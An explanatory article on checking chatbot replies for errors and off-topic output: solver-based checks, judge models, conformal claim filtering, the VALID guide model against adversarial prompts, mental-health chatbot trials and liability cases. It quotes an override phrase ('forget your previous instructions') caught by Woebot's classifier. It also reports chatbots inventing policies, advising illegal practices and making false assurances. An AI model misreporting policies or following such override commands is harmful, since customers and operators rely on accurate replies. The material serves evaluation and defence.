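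Three language models translate the text separately, and the solver compares their versions. By default, all three must agree before the check gives a verdict. This catches misreadings that differ between models, but not those that all three share. Some wrong translations also leave the verdict unchanged, and *LeanGuard* (2026) cites separate research on this problem. For example, if the models record 40 days as 50, the coat is too old either way, and nobody notices the error until the shop extends its return period to 45 days.

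Language models can also make mistakes when they translate the policy into rules. An and colleagues tried the system on Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a broad statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Exceptions follow later, for instance for passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The models turned the broad statement into a rule without exceptions, so the system marked a correct answer about a passenger refused boarding as Impossible. Other passages were ambiguous even to people. For example, the policy offers refunds after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim one.

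Correcting the rules took several person-hours. In June 2026 AWS added workflows that automate some of this, but according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the quality of the results still depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. In *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, Amazon Science puts translation from ordinary language first among the difficulties and expects to work on them for years.

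The check also misses anything for which the policy has no variable. Suppose the draft reads "It's too late to return the coat, but we can offer you store credit". The first half is Valid, but the second half never reaches the solver because the shop's policy has no variable for store credit. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. This may pass as Valid if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service should list such text as untranslated, but it doesn't block replies, so the operator's own program has to do that.

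A refund is easier to check than a reply about a refund. To refund an order, a language model sends another program a structured command, known as a tool call. *LeanGuard* uses trusted records to test such calls against a policy that people have reviewed. For example, a shop could take the date of purchase from its till, so no model would have to interpret "six weeks ago".

### What the 99% measures

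AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). An and colleagues also report a number above 99%, but it isn't accuracy in the usual sense.

The researchers tested the system on 563 questions with answers based on policy documents. Two thirds of the answers were right. Most of the wrong ones were right answers that the researchers had altered, for instance by deleting a condition or reversing the claim. The policies had been translated automatically, and nobody had corrected the translations. The researchers ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The system approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly.

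| Measure | How An and colleagues calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − wrong approvals ÷ all decisions (1 − 10/1,689) | 99.4% |
| Precision | Right approvals ÷ all approvals (169/179) | 94.4% |
| False positive rate | Wrong approvals ÷ all wrong answers (10/558) | 1.8% |
| Recall | Right approvals ÷ all right answers (169/1,131) | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Right verdicts ÷ all decisions (717/1,689) | about 42% |

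A checker that blocked every answer would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favors cautious checkers, but argue that operators want to know how likely any request is to end in a wrong approval. Customers, however, see only the approved answers, and in this test 1 in 18 of those was wrong.

The share of approved replies that are wrong depends on how many drafts are wrong. If 95% of the shop's drafts are right and the test's other rates apply to the shop, about 0.6% of the approved replies will be wrong, and the shop will be able to send only about 14% of its drafts.

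In the Ryanair study, correcting the rules reduced wrong approvals from two to none across 62 test cases and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%, though people had already used some of these cases to make the corrections. Feedback from the solver also helps. With policies from six businesses, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after a language model used this feedback to revise rejected answers up to three times. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which a customer waiting for a chat reply will notice.

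### Checkers that estimate support

Natural language inference models, which estimate whether one text implies another, can check a reply without a set of logical rules. The operator sets a threshold and blocks replies that score below it. Such a checker needs no list of variables, so it can at least assess the offer of store credit. MiniCheck is a network built for this purpose. A large language model can also do the check, but more slowly.

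An and colleagues ran several such checkers on the same 563 examples, and the table gives the results as percentages. SelfCheckGPT looks for disagreement between repeated answers. The FACTS Grounding row is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using one of that benchmark's prompts for judging support.

| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Right answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8 | 85.1 |
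| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 6.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8 | 45.0 |
| FACTS Grounding | 15.2 | 29.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1 | 13.7 |
| MiniCheck | 34.9 | 15.6 |

Suppose the shop's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. At these rates, MiniCheck would pass about 17 of the wrong ones and block about 150 good ones. Automated Reasoning checks would pass one wrong draft and block about 810 good ones. Blocking adds little work if the shop can send the exact text of the policy instead, but a lot if an employee has to answer.

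Amazon's researchers included their own product in this comparison, and their altered examples are not public. They also concede that answers altered by a fixed recipe may not resemble the mistakes language models make. The ranking could well change on ordinary customer questions, but *PL-Guard* (2026) reports the same trade-off for unsafe replies instead of false ones. With its checker, which applies explicit rules to a model's estimates, the chatbot complied with 0.5% of unsafe requests and refused 14.4% of harmless ones. With a language model acting as judge, it complied with 6.0% of unsafe requests and refused 5.2% of harmless ones.

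*Position* (2026), which argues for solvers, objects that a learned judge provides only probabilistic soundness, and that even strong judges miss too many violations to keep the violation rate below 1%. The table supports this for factual claims. But a solver that relies on language models for its translations also has an error rate, so the objection partly applies to Amazon's system.

Rewriting a draft until it passes lets more wrong answers through a lenient checker. In another of An and colleagues' experiments, a language model revised each rejected answer up to ten times. The FACTS Grounding checker eventually approved every answer, including answers to all 14 questions that the documents couldn't settle. Automated Reasoning checks approved one of those 14. Each retry is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the checker will approve, so an operator who allows retries should measure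 errors after the last one.

### Removing the doubtful claims

A check can also approve only part of a reply. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a draft into claims, score each claim and remove those below a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to limit the error rate.

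The best scores came from having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many of them contained the claim. For the shop, suppose the scores run from 0 to 1. "You can return the coat within 30 days with a receipt" gets 0.95, "We refund you within five working days" gets 0.70, and "A bank statement will do if you have lost the receipt" gets 0.55. With a threshold of 0.80, only the first claim reaches the customer.

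To find a threshold for an error limit of 10%, the shop could proceed like this:

1. It collects 99 questions from customers and has the chatbot draft and score its answers. An employee marks every claim as supported or unsupported.
2. For each question, it finds the lowest threshold that removes all the unsupported claims. If the highest-scoring unsupported claim has 0.70, this is a value just above 0.70.
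3. It sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.

The next question has a lowest safe threshold of its own, which nobody knows. If the question comes from the same source as the others, this value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the 99 known ones. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th value, and the filter then removes every unsupported claim. Therefore

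P(no unsupported claim remains) ≥ 90/100 = 90%

For n examples and an error limit α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It assumes nothing about the language model or the quality of the scores, so it would hold even if the scores were random. The threshold would then be so high that the filter would remove almost everything, and an empty reply counts as correct.

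The 90% is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of customers ask about ordinary returns, where 95% of the filtered replies are free of unsupported claims, and 20% ask about sale items, where only 70% are. The average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, so the shop meets its limit even though customers with sale items face an error rate of 30%. If the January sale raises the share of customers asking about sale items to 60%, the average falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80, so the overall error rate doubles from 10% to 20% without any change to the chatbot.

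The result also varies with the examples the shop happens to draw. In theory, the standard deviation is about three percentage points for 99 examples and a 10% limit. Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 questions in each of their three collections. They repeatedly used half to set the threshold and half to test it, and found a standard deviation of about nine points.

How much text the filter removes depends on the task. GPT-4's short biographies were the hardest case, with only about a quarter free of unsupported claims. The filter raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of all claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems removing a tenth raised it by about as much. One biography began as a list of four people called John Estes, and the filter left only the birth, death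 and profession of a blues guitarist.

Removing claims can separate a rule from its condition. If "You can return the coat within 30 days" and "You need the receipt" count as separate claims, the filter may remove only the second. An employee who marks the claims one by one may well accept the first, so the calibration wouldn't reveal the problem. The shop can avoid this by treating a rule and its conditions as one claim.

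Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 without documents, but the procedure would be the same for a chatbot that uses RAG. If the employee marks claims against the current policy, an answer drawn from an outdated leaflet counts as unsupported, so the limit covers search failures as well as model failures. If the model, search index or policy changes, the 99 examples are no longer representative and someone has to mark a new set.

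### No failures in 3,000 replies

An operator can also estimate the failure rate by counting bad replies to randomly drawn messages, without knowing how the chatbot or its checks work. If 300 messages produce no bad reply, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. With 3,000 messages, that upper limit falls to about 0.1% (1 − 0.05^(1/3000)). At that rate, a shop that sends 200,000 replies a year would still send about 200 bad ones. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million replies without a failure. A single bad reply among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

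The calculation is easy, but such tests go wrong when its conditions aren't met. Ten replies to each of 300 questions are not 3,000 independent samples, because a model that gets a question wrong once will tend to get it wrong every time. If reviewers miss half of the bad replies, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If testers fix a failure and rerun the same messages, a clean result proves little, so they need a new sample.

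After people had corrected the Ryanair rules, the system wrongly approved none of 18 bad answers. Even if those answers had been a random sample, 18 would be too few to rule out a false positive rate of 15%.

### A second model that never sees the question

A random sample of customers contains few people trying to make the chatbot misbehave. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on text outside the chatbot's subject, such as a plan for tax fraud from a health advice chatbot. The limit holds for every possible message, including one designed by an attacker.

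Their method, VALID, adds a small language model called the guide, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The main model drafts a reply y of N tokens to the message x. The program compares L(y|x), the probability that the main model gave the reply, with G(y), the guide's probability for the same text. The guide never receives the message, so an attacker can't address it directly. The program sends the reply only if

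log₂( L(y|x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

where the operator chooses k. Otherwise it asks for another draft, up to T times in all, and then declines to answer.

To get an off-topic text past this test, an attacker needs a message after which the main model gives that text a probability of at most 2^(kN) × G(y). But then the model will hardly ever write it. Over T attempts, whatever the message,

P(the chatbot sends y) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

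If k = 2, T = 1 and the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic reply a probability of 0.01, the limit is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

Emde and colleagues tried this with a medical chatbot, using a main model with 8 billion weights and a guide with 184 million. When they chose k so that the program rejected 10% of proper medical answers, 95% of the off-topic test texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. To get a limit of 10⁻⁵ for all the off-topic texts, the program had to reject 15% of proper answers. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

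Each of these tiny limits applies to one exact text. If there are 10¹² ways to word a plan for tax fraud, each with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the limits add up to 100, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add up the limits for all unwanted texts, so they check a finite collection of examples.

The guide also doesn't take the message into account, so it can accept a reply that doesn't suit the question. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot to someone who asks how often a tax report is due, but the guide would also accept it as an answer to how often one should shower.

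A small guide also cannot be expected to tell a true sentence from a similar false one. If it were trained on texts about shops, it would probably assign about the same probability to "Returns are accepted within 60 days" as to the same sentence with 30. VALID could keep a shop's chatbot from helping with tax fraud, but it would let a wrong return period through.

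## What do users and operators gain and lose with each approach?

In October 2023, Woebot Health began a trial comparing the two approaches in its mental health chatbot. The company randomly assigned 160 American adults, 79 to a rules-based version whose replies people had written in advance and 81 to a version in which a language model wrote the replies. Participants had two weeks to use the chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results.

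Both versions did the same few things. Woebot asked users how they felt. If they felt bad, it restated their problem, asked whether it had understood, and led them through an exercise in questioning negative thoughts. If they felt good, it asked them to write down three things they were grateful for.

In the generative version, a series of checks stood between the user and the language model:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. It kept such messages away from the model, and Woebot offered helplines.
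2. A second classifier caught messages that were off the topic, including gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". Woebot then steered the user back to the conversation.
3. Written instructions told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
4. A filter from Microsoft screened both the prompt and the draft for harmful content.
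5. A program checked that the draft had the required format and contained no word from a banned list.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no reply that broke the rules.

### What the users thought

| Measure | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with Woebot after three days, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
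| Problems that Woebot restated correctly, according to the user | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Exchanges per user | 267 | 342 |

Users were about equally satisfied with the two versions and felt about as close to one as to the other. They seem to have found the versions hard to tell apart. Woebot Health did not tell users which version they had, and 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, against 34% of the rules-based group. If everyone had to pick one or the other, about two thirds of each group thought a language model was writing to them.

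The trial was too small to show that the versions are equally good. Campellone and colleagues did not choose the sample size to detect differences, and they report averages without statistical tests. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true gap in satisfaction could range from about 2.5 points in favour of the rules-based version to 1.5 points in favour of the generative one.

The gap between 98% and 69% is too wide to be due to chance. It roughly measures coverage, since a language model can restate almost any problem in the user's own terms, while a rules-based chatbot has to fit the problem into a prepared category. But users judge paraphrases generously. In the published example, a user writes that the day was stressful and that they are depressed. Woebot replies that the stress seems to have left the user feeling down and asks whether that is right. The user's answer, "pretty much",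 counts as a success.

Better understanding also had little chance to improve results in this trial. In the full product, a user's problem determines which exercise Woebot offers. The trial version had only one exercise for people who felt bad, so a wrong category did little more than irritate them briefly. In a shop, a chatbot that misunderstood three customers in ten would send many of them the wrong policy.

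Preference can also depend on things that have little to do with the quality of an answer. In *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Roller and colleagues at Facebook compared retrieval-based and generative chatbots by asking people which of two speakers they would rather talk to. The generative chatbots did much better once the researchers forced them to write longer replies. A customer may well prefer a chatty reply that gets the return period wrong, and may not discover the error until she tries to return something.

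### No violations in 2,207 replies

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found none that gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. By the usual calculation for zero failures, the violation rate is at most about 0.14%, with 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/2207) ≈ 0.0014).

This calculation requires independent replies, and these came from only 81 people, or about 27 replies each. Replies to the same person share that person's troubles, vocabulary and earlier messages, so one unusual user can produce a run of failures. Something like this happened on a small scale. Woebot answered in Spanish three times, and all three replies went to the same user in the same session. (The paper counts them as passes in its results and calls them a "guardrail break" in its limitations.)

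A more cautious calculation treats each person as one observation. With no violation among 81 people, up to 3.6% of users could still see at least one violation in two weeks (95% confidence; 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036). Among 100,000 users, that would be 3,600 people. This limit applies only to people like those in the trial. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intention to do so, and a bad reply would be most dangerous to those people.

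The reviewers also defined a violation narrowly. One user said only that they were feeling "hungover", and Woebot replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers recorded the reply as undesirable but did not count it as a violation, because it was neither advice nor a diagnosis. Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred, but their four criteria did not cover whether a reply was true or supported by what the user had written.

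Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed all 15 authors, and the data are confidential. The main language model, text-davinci-003, dates from 2022. Current models are much more capable, so the 98% may well be easier to reach now, but the zero violations can't be assumed for a new model.

### Better than a waiting list

The Woebot trial measured what users liked, how well the chatbot understood them and whether its replies broke certain rules, but not whether anyone became less depressed. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, did measure whether users' depression improved.

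National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a trial of Therabot in 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them the chatbot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users trusted it about as much as they would a human professional.

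This is good evidence that a generative chatbot can help people who would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't show whether a scripted chatbot with the same daily prompts would have helped them as much. To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients between the two, as Woebot Health did, and measure symptoms, as the Dartmouth team did.

Therabot's safety record also depended partly on its staff. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, told a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that people monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary. OwnYourAI, an AI company that summarises the trial on its website, reports that staff intervened 15 times over risks such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as those giving medical advice. Patients had already received those 13 replies. A closed set of replies with no medical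 advice in it would have prevented that.

Therabot still needed writers. Jacobson's team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the replies were unsafe or useless. The team then had experts write example conversations for the model to imitate, whereas Woebot's users read the writers' own sentences.

### Why Woebot closed its app

Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced in April. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), in *What happened to Woebot?*, that the cause was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing the product. This had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) adds her view that AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

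This account comes from one person, a founder with reasons to prefer it to others, but it is at least consistent with how the FDA treats such products. Pamela Scott, an FDA official, said in November 2025 that the existing rules for digital treatments without AI also require well-controlled clinical trials. A reviewer can read every sentence in a scripted chatbot and still not know whether the conversations relieve depression. Woebot Health's approved scripts made its replies predictable but did not exempt the company from the expense of such trials.

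### What the FDA's advisers asked for

Scott was speaking at a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on generative AI in mental health. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI for mental health.

The committee discussed an imaginary product, a language model that a doctor prescribes as therapy to an adult with major depression who is not seeing a therapist. Members liked the idea of faster access to help, particularly where therapists are scarce. They worried about missed signs of danger, invented advice, and changes in the model's behaviour over time. Before approval, they wanted:

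- a stronger comparison than a waiting list
- results for daily functioning as well as symptom scores
- the rate at which the chatbot misses safety problems
- a first stage under a clinician's supervision

Neither trial would have satisfied them. Therabot's had the weak comparison, and Woebot's had a good comparison but no clinical result.

The committee members wanted the manufacturer to watch for changes in performance and for overuse after approval, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also lists a button that connects the user to further help with one tap, and a label that states who may prescribe the device and what its limits are. The committee was much less comfortable with a chatbot that diagnoses and treats people without a doctor. Its advice does not bind the FDA, but the law firm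 Orrick expects the agency to draw on it, according to *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). Orrick also expects that manufacturers will have to show that their products work across languages, and Woebot's team had not planned for Spanish.

Updates are harder to regulate than the first version. The FDA lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its application, along with the tests each change must pass, so that it doesn't have to reapply every time. TechInformed reports a proposal that these tests should include rerunning situations that previously produced bad replies. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, told the committee that evaluating a constantly changing system was nearly impossible. Jacobson thought developers should do the testing and the FDA should audit their methods. An operator of a scripted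 chatbot can check updates more easily because she can compare two versions of the script line by line, though she also needs to test any new classifier.

One way to get FDA clearance for a language model is to leave the dangerous decision to another part of the system. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes UpDoc, a diabetes app that the agency cleared in December 2025. A language model talks with the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan from the patient's doctor. As with Genie, the model can still misreport what the patient said or the dose the algorithm calculated.

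### Air Canada's ninety days

A wrong reply about a refund does less harm than one about insulin, but someone still has to pay for the mistake. The best-known decision on who pays is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that anyone who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but did not receive the reduction. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

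Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and rejected it. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages and C$161.14 in interest and fees, C$812.02 in all.

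A person may have written the Air Canada chatbot's reply, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026), for instance, calls the 90-day rule a fabricated policy. The tribunal's decision does not explain how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies let language models write to their customers. The reply had emphasis and a working link, and the employee wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. These details fit a badly written stored reply at least as well as a generated one.

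How the chatbot composed its sentences made no difference to the result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Rivers never asked about it, and wrote that it didn't matter whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision also has limited weight. As a Canadian small-claims decision, it does not bind courts in the United States, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a website for legal articles.

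The method could still affect whether a court finds the operator careless. Air Canada offered no evidence of how it had tried to keep its chatbot accurate. Another operator could show that an editor approved each stored reply, or that it tested and checked its generative system. It is hard to predict which evidence would persuade a court. An editor's approval is simpler to prove, but it also shows that a person read the incorrect reply and approved it.

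### Cursor, MyCity and a used BMW

A chatbot's false claims can also harm its operator without a court case. In April 2025 some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one device logged them out on another. The company's support chatbot told them that this was a new policy of one device per subscription. The chatbot had clearly invented this policy, whereas it is less clear that the chatbot in the Air Canada case invented its claim. Some Cursor users believed the chatbot and threatened to cancel, and the company apologised and began to label AI-written support replies.

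New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in autumn 2023, was supposed to help business owners follow the city's rules. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told them they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both illegal. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel and insisted, "That can't happen to government."

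The city corrected some answers, narrowed the range of questions and made users accept a warning about errors. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone. A warning may protect an operator to some extent, but it doesn't make a chatbot useful to someone who has to check every answer with a lawyer.

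In 2026, a Canadian BMW dealership honoured its chatbot's mistaken offer of C$27,162.79 for a customer's used X3, without a ruling requiring it to. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* reports the sales manager's explanation that, after a miscommunication by an employee, the chatbot mistook the amount the customer owed for the amount the dealership would pay. The dealership first refused to honour the offer, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. A template with a blank for the price would have produced the same error if the program had filled in the wrong number.

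### Munich and Hangzhou

In one recent case, the way the text was produced mattered. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a summary had wrongly accused a publisher of running subscription scams. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation if it repeats the claims.

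German law has long protected Google from much of the liability for its search results because they link to other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the court refused to extend this protection to the AI summaries: they are worded differently from their sources, they contained claims that appeared in none of those sources, and the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Google is set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

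The court distinguished between pointing to someone else's text and writing new text. This matters for search engines and chatbots that answer from other people's websites, because their operators may be protected when they retrieve a passage but not when they generate a summary. The distinction would not help the clothes shop, because its returns policy is its own statement whether the chatbot quotes it, fills it into a template or paraphrases it.

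A Chinese court reached the opposite result on a different kind of claim. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a user named Liang asked an AI platform about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. The chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court decided that neither the error nor the promise expressed a legal intention, so the developer did not have to pay. A company would find it harder to argue that a scripted offer lacked legal intention, since an employee wrote it and presumably meant customers to read it. The argument may also be harder to make for a shop's own chatbot, because customers reasonably expect a shop to know its own prices.

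These decisions do not exempt operators of either kind of chatbot from responsibility for its replies. The outcomes depended on whose statement the reply was, whether anyone could reasonably rely on it, and whether it expressed an intention. The method of generation affected some of these questions but did not settle any of them for an ordinary business. It is also unclear how an operator and its supplier should divide responsibility. At the FDA meeting, Jacobson said that developers should bear most of it when their tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister, of the health technology company Verily, observed that it currently usually falls on whoever deploys the tool.

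### Who else got that answer?

A chatbot can also get its operator into trouble without saying anything false. The analysis on Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who writes "That transfer was not mine." American rules require a bank to investigate once it receives valid notice of an error in an electronic transfer. If the chatbot replies politely and accurately but nobody passes the message on, the bank may miss its deadline. Whether a chat message counts as valid notice depends on its content and on the bank's stated procedures.

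Generative chatbots are more likely than knowledge-base ones to recognise a complaint in words that no author listed. But a program also has to open a case, and the operator needs a record that it did. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau named missed disputes as a recurring risk of chatbots, along with wrong answers and poor access to human staff. Its paper expressly created no new obligations, but a bank could use it as a list of things to test.

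After a wrong reply, an operator may also have to find out who else received it. If the shop's scripted chatbot kept sending "30 days" after the policy had changed to 60, the owner can search the log for that entry and get a complete list of the customers. A language model may have given them the same wrong answer in many different wordings. For each reply, she then needs the full text, the policy text the model received and the model version. She also has to search by meaning, which will return some customers who got correct replies and miss some who got the wrong one.
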